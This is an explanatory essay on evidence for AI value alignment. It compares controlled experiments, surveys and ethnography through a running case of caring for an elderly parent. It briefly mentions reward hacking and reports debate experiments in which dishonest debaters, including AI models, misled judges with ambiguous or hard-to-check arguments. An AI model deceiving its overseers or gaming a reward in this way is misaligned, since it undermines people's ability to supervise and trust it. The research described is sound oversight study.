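# Controlled tests and open-ended description as evidence of human values for AI

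## What it means to learn and check human values, and what a researcher can control

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with what people value. Nobody has written those values down as a complete set of rules, so developers look for evidence about people, such as answers to questions, choices between options, records of conversations, and accounts of how people live. Researchers disagree about which evidence to trust. Some want controlled experiments, surveys with fixed answers, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI models, while others want interviews, fieldwork, and people's own accounts of their lives. Psychologists had a similar disagreement in the 1940s.

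How researchers define "values" influences which evidence they prefer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on people in alignment research, defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, once reflection has corrected the choice and with allowance for differences between groups. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, treat values as forces behind attitudes and behaviour that often work indirectly, through routines and norms. Researchers who use the choice-based definition will tend to run experiments that vary the options, while those who think values work through routines will doubt that any single choice reveals much.

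A widower's memory is failing, and his children are working out what they owe him. His daughter works full time and lives ten minutes away, while his son lives abroad and sends money. The daughter asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to look after her father. A developer who wants the chatbot to answer well needs evidence about what people in such families value and a way to tell whether the answer respects it.

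### Learning values and checking them

Learning human values means gathering human data and training a system on it, and checking means testing whether the trained system respects what people value. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into forward alignment, which is training, and backward alignment, which is gathering evidence about the trained system and governing it. Developers use what they find in backward alignment to revise the requirements for the next round of training. Backward alignment is broader than checking because it includes regulation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the terms as Ji does, but *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses "backward" for changing the parameters of an already trained model, which is closer to further learning than to checking.

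To train an AI system on human data, developers often first build a reward model, which scores the system's outputs. They have a chat model write two replies to the daughter's question, and a human evaluator marks the better one. After many such comparisons on many questions, they train the reward model to give each reply a score, r, so that the replies people preferred get higher scores. In the usual formula, the probability that an evaluator prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A scores one point higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model.

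The comparison doesn't record why the evaluator preferred a reply. She may have chosen it because it took the father's wishes seriously or because it was longer. Ji and colleagues add that a single reward model may represent a diverse society poorly, and that a system can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility that asking "Do you prefer A or B?" gives less accurate answers than asking for the preference in light of a particular argument.

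Checking a model's values requires different evidence from training it. Training data has to be plentiful and in a form an algorithm can use, whereas a good check has to be a case where a badly aligned model would visibly fail. If the evaluators all favour replies that tell daughters to give up their jobs, the model will learn to give such replies, and similar people scoring a test will pass it. Tzeng and Dignum divide the work into verification, which checks whether developers built the intended values into the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether the system's decisions align with human values or the principles of a society. A chatbot whose developers started from the wrong values could pass verification and fail validation.

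Some checks force the model to choose between values. *C-VARC* (2025), a corpus of Chinese value rules, comes with dilemmas in which two of the options follow different rules, and some of the conflicts concern family duties. At least two models chose differently in 7,191 of the 10,998 dilemmas (65.4 per cent). So the models rank competing duties differently, but the count doesn't show which ranking people would endorse.

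In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) let the models answer more freely. They used language models to generate 1,000 short moral cases and made noisy copies by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat history. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions, and a program measured how similar the paired lists were in meaning. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. This method can detect when noise distracts a model, but not when a model gives the same wrong list twice. To address that, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with human judgements of clean cases.

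### Three kinds of control

People who praise or criticise "controlled" evidence are often talking about different things. A researcher has control over conditions when she decides, often at random, which situation or question each person or model faces. She has control over answers when she fixes in advance which answers they can give. And she has control over sampling when she decides whose answers or behaviour she collects. Any of these can be present without the others. The table crosses control over conditions with control over answers, using the widower's family. (Ethnography, in the last cell, is long observation of people, and conversation with them, where they live or work.)

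| | Researcher fixes the answers | People answer or act in their own way |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher assigns the situation | Randomised forced choice: respondents read that the son lives nearby or that he lives abroad, then pick "the daughter cuts her hours" or "the family pays a carer" | Randomised scenario answered freely: respondents read one of the same two versions, then write what the family should do and why |
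| Researcher takes situations as they come | Standing opinion survey: everyone rates one statement about adult children's duty on a five-point scale | Ethnography or chat records: a fieldworker follows the family for months, or a researcher reads what the daughter typed to a chatbot |

The bottom-left cell causes the most confusion, because a big survey looks like an experiment. The World Values Survey instructs its interviewers to read every question exactly as written and in the same order. One item in its German data for 2017–2018 asks about children's duty to care for an ill parent. The catalogue entry, the World Values Survey's *It is children duty to take care of ill parent* (2023), lists 1,528 cases. Of these, 730 agreed or agreed strongly, 553 disagreed or disagreed strongly, and 230 took the middle option. (These are raw counts and, according to the catalogue, should not be read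 as figures for the German population.) The researchers controlled the wording, the order and the answer options, but they did not assign people their circumstances, such as having a sick father, a brother abroad or a decent nursing home in town.

That limits what we can conclude from the answers. Hess, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar item from the European Values Study in *You will take care of me when I am old*. Support for the duty was lower among women than men, and lower in countries with high health spending and high female employment. Countries that spend more on health also differ in many other ways, and the survey cannot separate these possible causes, so it does not show that raising health spending weakens the sense of duty. Researchers call this problem confounding.

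An experiment can include open-ended questions. A project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to telephone a national sample of adults, chosen by random dialling, and give each person one randomly chosen version of a family story. In each paragraph of the story, an older relative needs help, and divorces and remarriages change the family. After each paragraph, respondents say what a character should do and give their own reasons. The randomisation works just as well whether or not the researchers supply a list of reasons to tick. *Financial responsibilities toward older parents and stepparents following divorce and remarriage* reports a study that used similar stories with 1,121 respondents and put their answers on an ordered scale. Belief in a duty to help financially weakened after a divorce or remarriage, and it was weaker for stepparents than for parents.

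Sampling matters for every row of the table. Chat records could be a random draw from everything that users typed in a year, or they could come from forty volunteers. Researchers also need to sample situations as well as people, and they forget this more often. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, accused his colleagues of a double standard in how they sampled the two. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives an example: psychologists would carefully sample anywhere from 50 to several hundred people, ask them all to judge the character of the same one person, and then report how well people in general judge others.

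### Four studies of the same obligation

Suppose four researchers take up the widower's case. The first runs the forced choice from the table. With enough respondents, she can measure how much the son's distance shifts the burden onto the daughter, and because she assigned the versions at random, she can attribute the shift to the distance. She will not learn that many families would do something she left off the list, such as bringing the son home for the summer. She also will not learn whether her respondents would do for their own fathers what they recommend to a stranger.

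A second researcher uses a rating scale, which lets him compare countries and decades more easily than the others can. He measures agreement with a general statement about adult children that doesn't specify the father, the kind of care or the cost. Understanding Society's *Adult children should care for parents* records about 27 per cent of the cases in two rounds of a British household survey as "neither agree nor disagree". Some of those people may not care and others may feel strongly that it depends on the parent, but the scale records the same answer for both.

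Interviews can show what people's sense of family duty depends on. In *Caught Between Filial Piety and Reciprocity*, an undergraduate thesis based on 41 in-depth interviews with educated young Chinese adults, Hsu (2025) finds a norm of reciprocity emerging between parents and children. A questionnaire on filial piety might have missed this unless its author had already thought to ask about reciprocity. *Negotiating Family Responsibilities*, a study of British kinship that includes verbatim accounts of conversations with family members, presents help between relatives as something they negotiate over time, rather than something that follows automatically from being a son or daughter. If so, forced choices and rating scales require people to give an immediate answer to a question that families settle only gradually. But interviews may miss people's motives. Researchers writing on The Society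 Pages note that people use shared ideas about family duty to justify and explain their conduct to others, and they may do the same with an interviewer.

The fourth researcher spends months with the family. She sees who answers the phone at three in the morning and notices that the son sends instructions with his money. Her notes can become what anthropologists call thick description, an account of actions that includes their context and their meaning for the people involved. Hers is the only method here that records care the daughter gives without thinking it worth mentioning. But the daughter lives closest, is the only woman, and perhaps has the most forgiving employer, and watching one family, however long, won't show which of these made her the carer. The family also agreed to be observed at home, which many would not. Chat records don't require an observer, but they contain only what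 the daughter chose to type.

These are closer to readings of four different things than to better and worse readings of one quantity. The four things are a judgement about strangers, support for a public norm, a person's account of herself, and a practice. The daughter could disagree with the survey statement, tell the interviewer that she is only repaying her father, and still turn up every evening, and none of the four researchers would have made a mistake.

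### What validity means, and what "ecological validity" used to mean

The mistake would come in the labelling. A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. If the second researcher publishes his results as "sense of obligation to parents", he has to show that disagreement with the statement reflects a weak sense of obligation and not, for instance, a belief that trained nurses do the job better. The problem gets harder when the respondent is a model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews many studies that gave AI models tests built for people, such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Some of these studies found the models' moral answers inconsistent, so a model's score for "loyalty" may not reflect any stable trait, which makes it hard to interpret.

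A study has internal validity if it shows that one thing caused another. The forced choice has internal validity for the effect of the son's distance on respondents' answers. A finding has external validity if it holds for other people, settings and times. The forced choice may have little external validity, because a result from people reading a story on a screen may not hold in the widower's house.

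Roughly, control over conditions improves internal validity, and control over sampling improves external validity. Control over answers improves neither, but it makes answers easy to count and compare, which is very useful. It also puts construct validity at risk whenever the list of options leaves out what people actually think.

The term "ecological validity", which comes up constantly in these debates, has changed its meaning. Brunswik used it for the correlation between a cue that someone can perceive and a fact that she cannot perceive directly. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer guessing a stranger's age. The ecological validity of a visible cue is its correlation with the stranger's true age. Its correlation with the observer's guesses is a separate measure, called cue utilisation. If the daughter judges her father's decline by the unopened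 letters on his table, the ecological validity of the letters is how strongly they correlate with the decline. In Brunswik's sense, ecological validity was a property of the environment and had nothing to do with whether an experiment was realistic.

Today "ecological validity" usually means that a study resembles "real life" or that its results carry over to it. Hammond calls this newer usage a corruption in *Representative Design*. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that critics use the term to dismiss experiments without stating what they mean by it, and that researchers would do better to specify the context they want to understand. The looser sense is still well established. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology* counts ten studies, 14.1 per cent of those it reviewed, that used "ecological" mainly to mean real-world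 relevance.

The modern users mostly want what Brunswik called representative design, which means sampling situations from the setting you want to generalise to, as you would sample people from a population. Randomised stories conflict with this because they can break links that exist in that setting. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* points out that older people run a higher risk of certain diseases, and that an experimenter who varies age systematically tends to erase the link. Similarly, an experimenter who crosses the father's health with the daughter's distance will produce combinations at rates not found in any real neighbourhood. Her defenders will answer that she breaks such links deliberately, to tell two causes apart. But Brunswik argued, as *Keep it real* recounts, that hand-picking a few variables often fails to isolate the one of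 interest.

Experimental psychologists had two replies to him, according to Hammond: nobody can sample situations, and they had no wish to generalise beyond the laboratory anyway. The second reply is reasonable for someone testing a theory, but not for a developer whose chatbot will have to answer the daughter. The first is weaker now, because a log of conversations is a population of situations that a researcher can sample, though it includes only the situations that people bring to a chatbot. Benchmarks are seldom built by sampling in this way. Kilov and colleagues filled a grid of 200 kinds of moral case with five examples of nearly every kind, favouring the clearest ones. Their benchmark covers the taxonomy evenly, but how often a kind of case appears in it is unrelated to how often people face that kind of case.

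## The case for controlled experiments and benchmarks

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* at OpenAI in 2019, when AI safety researchers often tested their ideas on video games, robots and simple simulated worlds. They thought the field was neglecting the human side of the problem, and they asked social scientists to run experiments on people. (Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss soon replied that AI needs qualitative social science too.)

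Irving and Askell start from the claim that values are too complex to write down. They use "values" to mean all of a person's detailed preferences, not general goals such as happiness or loyalty. Those preferences also depend on facts that a machine has to get right first. A system can't follow a rule that mentions gender unless it can recognise gender, and Irving and Askell cite a study of commercial classifiers that failed on 1 per cent of white men but on up to 34 per cent of black women. Since developers can't write values down as rules, they have to rely on people's judgements of particular cases, as they do when they train a reward model. The widower's daughter probably can't state the rule for when a parent's needs outweigh a career, but she may be able to say which of two replies is better.

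People often answer such questions badly. They have biases, they may lack the medical and legal knowledge to say whether an injury was malpractice, and some problems are too big to think through. The right answer can also differ between communities, and what the researcher learns then depends on the wording. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who chooses how much to give back. According to Irving and Askell, asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return could reveal the local norm, but asking how much most players *do* return would not. OpenAI's summary of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the word "morally" appears in the question, and that people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complicated.

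If the way of asking changes the answer, a developer has to decide which way gives better answers. Irving and Askell's standard is the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge, and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell warn that it may not be well defined for real people. But even a rough version of the standard supports their conclusion that researchers have to try different formats on people and compare the results, because nobody can tell by reasoning alone which format comes closest. This argument is persuasive because anyone who trains a model on human answers, including interview transcripts, has already chosen a way of asking and can only decide whether to test it.

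### People in place of machines

The format they examined most closely was debate. Two AI systems give rival answers to a question and argue, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports but can follow the argument. They hoped that the best strategy in this game would be to tell the truth.

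Debate helps a judge reach better answers than she would alone if she drops a bias once a debater points it out. If she likes hearing her bias confirmed, she will reach worse answers, because the debaters will learn to appeal to it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people meet it.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead, two to debate and a third to judge. The experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The debaters have to be skilled, because an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is only weak evidence that honesty is the winning strategy.

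A debate experiment also needs a suitable task. The researchers must know the true answer to score the result, but the judge must not know it, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, and neither should be able to write out a complete proof within the time limit. The judge needs some facts she can check; she could not assess a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Tone of voice, eye contact or a long pause should not give the liar away, because an AI might have no such tells. There must be enough questions and people for statistics. Ideally, the task would also involve known biases and resemble real work in science, mathematics or ethics. Irving and Askell admit that some of these requirements conflict. A known answer and a realistic ethical question are perhaps the hardest to combine.

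"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small game that meets most of the requirements on the list. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater tells the truth and the other lies, and both draw rectangles on the hidden picture to support their claims. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only information in the game guaranteed to be true. In one game, the honest player marks a dog's floppy ear, and the liar calls part of the same patch a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that the cat's head would then have to be where the picture shows brick. Each exchange narrows the disagreement to a smaller region, until one pixel could settle it.

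The honest player won most of Irving and Askell's informal games, but they did not trust the result. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and people are bad at lying fluently that fast, but an AI might not be.

### The debate the liar won

They also tried debates between experts on questions from theoretical computer science, such as whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and BPP contains those it can solve reasonably fast if it may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. The debaters could quote a snippet of a definition from Wikipedia. To avoid giving away who was lying through anything but the arguments, they wrote the transcript with very little contact with a layperson and then showed it to other lay judges. Even the layperson who had been present sided with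 the liar.

The layperson judging the debate had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know this, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, Irving and Askell let a judge interrupt with questions throughout, then gave the transcript to a second set of judges. All the judges identified the honest debater.

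The two debates are weak evidence that the new format works, because there was only one in each format, the topic changed along with the format, and Irving and Askell say that the transcripts are not real data. The diagnosis is more convincing, and it came from watching the debates. A tally of verdicts would have shown only that the judge was wrong. That could equally mean a biased judge, a very skilled liar or a weak honest debater, and each of those problems needs a different fix. So the most useful practical lesson in a paper that argues for controlled experiments came from open-ended observation. A controlled comparison would still be needed to show that letting the judge interrupt works.

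OpenAI's human experiments in 2020 showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making long arguments whose flaw was hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute.

### What the experiments have measured

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) carried out the plan on a larger scale. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and had them argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. For comparison, some judges heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of sessions with one adviser.

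The judge's score can be computed only if the correct answer is known. She reported how likely she thought each answer was, and her score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who gave the correct answer 80 per cent after two extra rounds scored about −0.42, while one who put 99 per cent on the wrong answer lost more than 6 points. Over many debates, a judge would score best by reporting what she really believed.

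Michael and colleagues also examined the cases in which the judge reached the wrong verdict. In 46 per cent of those from human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate was no better than a single adviser.

AI systems have since become good enough to play the roles Irving and Askell intended for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a recent model argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and collected verdicts from 507 people across five experiments. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a false belief about the topic. In the main comparison, debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser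 made no reliable difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance.

These gains are modest, since more than two in five of the human verdicts were still wrong. Results from other studies are mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it has not consistently beaten asking the judge without a debate. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work on supervising AI and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

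Even so, a developer choosing between two formats can use numbers like these, and Irving and Askell thought that comparisons would hold up better than absolute scores. "Format A beats format B" may still be true of future systems when "format A works 90 per cent of the time" is not. They also answered the complaint that laboratories don't resemble life. Most social scientists want to describe people going about their everyday lives, whereas a developer builds the setting in which people will judge the AI. She can train the judges, drop the poor ones and forbid misleading styles of argument, so the experiment is close to the situation she has to generalise to. This argument applies to the judging sessions, but not to later use of the finished chatbot, such as when the daughter asks it about her father.

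### Surveys as a yardstick for models

Experiments of this kind help developers decide how to collect judgements. Developers also need something to compare a trained model with, and Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) argued in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that public opinion surveys provide it. To study a model's opinions, researchers must choose topics that matter, get answers they can analyse, and find human answers to compare them with. Survey researchers have worked on these same problems for decades.

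The surveys came from the Pew Research Center, which draws on a panel of about 10,000 Americans. Pew recruits them through a random sample of postal addresses and gives tablets to some households without internet access. Its researchers test the wording in focus groups and interviews. They often ask a question in open-ended form first and use the replies to decide which answers to offer. A well-made closed question is therefore based on open-ended research, unlike a benchmark question whose author simply invents the options.

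Santurkar and colleagues asked nine language models 1,498 of these questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the distribution of answers among the public and in 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered answers, the score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the people's. Suppose there are four answers and people split evenly between the second and third. A model that always picks the second is half a step off on average and scores 0.83, while one that always picks the fourth is 1.5 steps off and scores 0.5.

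All nine models, since replaced by newer ones, matched the American public less well than any of the 60 groups did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Every model matched widowed people and people over 65 poorly. One model usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, so it missed the disagreement among real Democrats. A researcher could detect this only by comparing the model with the full distribution of Democrats' answers. Looking only at each group's most common answer would have suggested that the model represented Democrats well.

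Using the same test also makes results comparable. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, argues that each benchmark built on moral theories uses its own set of norms, which makes differences between scores hard to interpret. Researchers who study what people actually believe can draw on established datasets and instruments, and any number of models can answer the same items.

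Closed questions are also cheap. Pew has already paid for the human answers, so testing another model costs little more than running it. Volume matters most in training. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people for tens of millions of short interactions, and no team of fieldworkers could collect that many.

Closed tests are also easy to repeat. Santurkar and colleagues reran their analysis with different prompts and a different answer order, and their results held. A developer can ask the same questions after every round of training and see which answers changed. Nobody can repeat a fieldworker's months in the widower's house or randomly assign his family's circumstances.

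Santurkar and colleagues call their measure a probe and warn developers against blindly optimising for it, since a model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices. They also leave open whether a model's multiple-choice answers match what it says in ordinary conversation.

### Contested values have no answer key

A test needs correct answers, and philosophers dispute whether ethical questions have any. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that anyone who benchmarks ethics tacitly assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Surveying people's opinions doesn't establish such facts. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), researchers who use people's choices in dilemmas as a standard often think they are measuring ethics when they are measuring sociology. Santurkar and colleagues avoid this mistake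 by claiming only to measure whose opinions a model reflects, but a developer can't use their score to determine whose opinions the model should reflect.

The problem is worse in debate experiments because of how researchers choose the questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an experiment with 30 human judges, used only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This filter makes sense for an experiment that needs an answer key, but it excludes every question on which careful readers disagree, and questions about contested values are of that kind.

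Irving and Askell anticipated this problem. Developers need debate only when they have no other source of truth to train on, but without one they can't measure whether debate works. Irving and Askell propose starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenters know, finding out which formats and judges lead to the truth there, and then moving gradually to harder and more value-laden questions. For some of the questions in between, part of the answer is known. In one well-known field experiment, economists sent about 5,000 résumés to employers under names that sounded either white or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so a researcher could test whether debate reduces its influence. Similarly, a developer could swap the son and the daughter in the story of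 the widower's family and see whether the advice about who should give up a job changes.

Beyond such cases, the extension assumes that a value-laden question has a better answer for judges to find. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda likewise assumes that a model's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". *AI alignment is a human problem*, a later paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, treats the matter as unresolved and lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

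It also assumes that value disputes ultimately depend on something the judge can check, as the dispute in the photograph game did. In the daughter's case, the judge can check her father's savings, the price of a carer and what he has said he wants. But two debaters could agree on all of that and still disagree about how much of her life she owes him, and no further fact would show that either was lying.

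This approach also assumes that good judges of fact are good judges of value. Irving and Askell list transfer between domains as an open question. Carro and colleagues tested a much narrower kind of transfer, from one question about a technology to another about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which they report as transfer, but their own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of an effect.

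Adding judges makes a majority verdict more reliable only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 independent judges is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but that falls to about 25 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. A researcher can check how accurate the judges are on a factual question, but not on a contested one. The calculation also assumes that judges make independent mistakes, and people who share a bias don't.

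Researchers have begun to run debates on questions that have no correct answer to score against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and measured the persuasiveness and quality of the models' arguments instead. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, but their arguments for the other side were rated higher in quality. With known answers, the researchers could have checked which measure tracked the truth.

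Irving and Askell propose a fallback. Where people turn out to be poor judges, or still disagree after reflection, developers can stop the AI from claiming to know the answer and leave the question to further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually safe, if not always best. That is reasonable advice for a system about to do something catastrophic, but it helps the daughter less, because she is still doing the caring while the chatbot declines to take a side.

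## The case for open-ended description

Sloane and Moss answered Irving and Askell's call for experiments in the same year with a short comment, *AI's social sciences deficit*. They complained that technologists were using only the quantitative part of the social sciences. Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit* quotes them calling it "misguided" to frame social issues only in ways that suit measurement in abstract lab situations or thought experiments. They wrote that AI fails people in real life, not in a lab.

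Sloane and Moss object to both numbers and laboratories, but a study can use one without the other. Irving and Askell defended laboratories for the sessions in which people judge an AI, whereas Sloane and Moss were thinking of people who only encounter the finished system.

Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan argued for fieldwork in the same journal in 2021, in *On the importance of ethnographic methods in AI research*. They had studied the Delhi Police, whose staff mapped crime hotspots by hand as the basis for a predictive system called CMAPS. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan reports that staff told her people in poor areas were always fighting each other, and that women there who reported sexual harassment were mostly teaching men a lesson. She argues that call takers with these preconceptions can miscategorize calls from such areas,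 which distorts the map. The police's location database was also poor, which disadvantaged people without standard addresses, especially in temporary settlements. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that she wouldn't call these problems purely technical.

The obvious benchmark, which tests whether the system predicts next month's recorded calls, would have missed this. A system that had absorbed the call takers' prejudices would do well, because the same people will record next month's calls. Somebody had to listen to the call takers to notice it. But listening doesn't show how many calls end up in the wrong category, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to correct the map or abandon it. An experimenter could find out by playing call takers the same call with different addresses.

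### The wink and the twitch

Anthropologists had argued for decades about what fieldwork is for. The best-known answer comes from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, while the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the second boy is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they share, without the others noticing. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. Unsure of his talent, he first practises at home in front of a mirror, where a camera would again record the same movement.

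The thin description of the boy at the mirror is that he is "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", while the thick description is that he is rehearsing a parody of a friend's wink. A slow-motion film that timed the eyelid to the millisecond would be detailed but still thin, because it would leave out what the movement means to these boys. Similarly, a bank statement shows that the widower's son sends money every month, but not what the payments mean. He may be doing his share, sending money instead of doing his share, or keeping a say in his father's affairs, and he and his sister may disagree about which.

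Geertz also gives a real case from Morocco in 1912, which an informant recounted in 1968. Robbers from a tribe rebelling against the French raided the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. By custom, Cohen could claim several times the value of his stolen goods. A French captain couldn't officially let him collect, but told him to go ahead at his own risk. Cohen set out with a sheikh and some armed men and seized the tribe's flock, and after long talks the tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. When he drove them home, the French took him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep.

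Everyone could count the sheep, but Cohen and the tribesmen regarded them as damages paid according to the rules, while the French took them as evidence that he was working with the rebels. If French officers had labelled a dataset of journeys into rebel territory, they would have marked Cohen's as espionage, and adding more journeys labelled by the same officers would not have corrected the mistake.

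Geertz concluded that the study of culture is an interpretive science "in search of meaning" and not an experimental one in search of laws. An experimenter who varies how far away the son lives is looking for something like a law, a regular link between a circumstance and a judgement. Geertz would ask what the son's money means in this family. He compared the work to literary criticism, and he admitted that an ethnographer's data are already interpretations, "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they are doing.

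Geertz was also arguing against a school of anthropologists whose goal closely resembles value alignment. Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. On this view, describing a culture means writing rules that would let a stranger pass for a native, which Geertz called "an ethnographic algorithm". He objected that this puts culture inside people's heads, when a wink works only because it belongs to a public code. He may be right about culture, but a developer could reply that a chatbot whose behaviour users find acceptable is exactly what she wants. Such rules could still be useful to her, but Geertz's argument gives her a reason to doubt that she could write them by asking individuals what they believe.

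### What gets lost when everyone answers in the same terms

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) applies Geertz's ideas to the systems that sort and score people today. It starts from the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility. A state can act only on information it can process, so it describes all its citizens in standard terms and loses whatever doesn't fit them. A music service records which songs a listener skipped, but not whether she was working or had friends round. A hospital tracks readmissions and length of stay, but the patient may care about getting back to a life she recognises.

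The standard terms cause more of the damage than the numbers do, so Kommers and colleagues insist that thick is not the same as qualitative. A passage of text can be thin, a figure built from several variables can include some context, and thickness is a matter of degree. Letting people answer in their own words allows thick description but doesn't guarantee it. If a researcher gives the daughter an empty text box and she types "it's fine", he has open-ended data but knows almost nothing.

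They list five difficulties in representing meaning on a large scale. One is that meaning depends on context, and adding a person's country, language and ethnicity as variables does not supply that context. There is also often no single correct reading. A "dog whistle", for example, sounds harmless to most listeners but carries a hostile message to a few, so a system that stores one meaning for it is wrong about one of the audiences. Researchers also need both the insider's and the outsider's accounts. A gambler talks about slot machines and hitting it big, while an AI researcher describes the same situation as an "n-armed bandit" with sparse rewards.

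The fourth difficulty, which applies most directly to surveys, is that rating scales measure how much something means to a person but not what it means to her. The widower's son and daughter could both rate caring for their father nine out of ten, the daughter because she is repaying him and the son because he feels guilty about leaving. Finally, meaning changes, and measuring it can change it further. Kommers and colleagues cite evidence that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them. A chatbot that asks the daughter to reflect on her duty may therefore change the duty she feels.

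Their remedy is to have language models write and process thick descriptions, with human experts checking the work. They think the most promising technique is coding, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories. In their example, a researcher studying distress on social media writes a paragraph describing how people punctuate when they are enraged, then scores each post from 0 (absent) to 3 (highly present). An expert now has to design a new scheme for each study. Kommers and colleagues would let a model draft the scheme for each situation, and they would then compare its results with those of professional coders.

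This remedy still ends in numbers, so the real disagreement seems to be about when to fix the categories. Kommers and colleagues want to fix them after reading what people wrote. Pew's researchers already do something similar when they draft their answer options, so the proposal is closer to a well-made survey than the title *Meaning Is Not A Metric* implies. However, Pew writes one set of options for everybody, while the proposal would allow a new set for each situation. Kommers and colleagues also admit that their method might apply one culture's standards everywhere while making this harder to notice, and that a government could use it to read its citizens' private writing.

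### The context missing from a preference

Training data lose context too. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical evaluator who asks a chatbot for help with stress and receives two replies, one practical and one sympathetic. She is under acute stress that day and picks the sympathetic one. The data contain her choice but not her state of mind, so the reward model learns that sympathy is better in general.

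Suppose stressed evaluators prefer a sympathetic reply to a practical one 90 per cent of the time, calm evaluators prefer it 20 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the evaluators are stressed. The sympathetic reply then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 per cent of the comparisons. Under the usual formula for reward models, its score is about 0.8 points higher than the practical reply's. That gap applies to every user who asks the question, including calm ones, who would choose the practical reply 80 per cent of the time. Hiring more evaluators from the same pool would make the misleading score more precise but wouldn't correct it.

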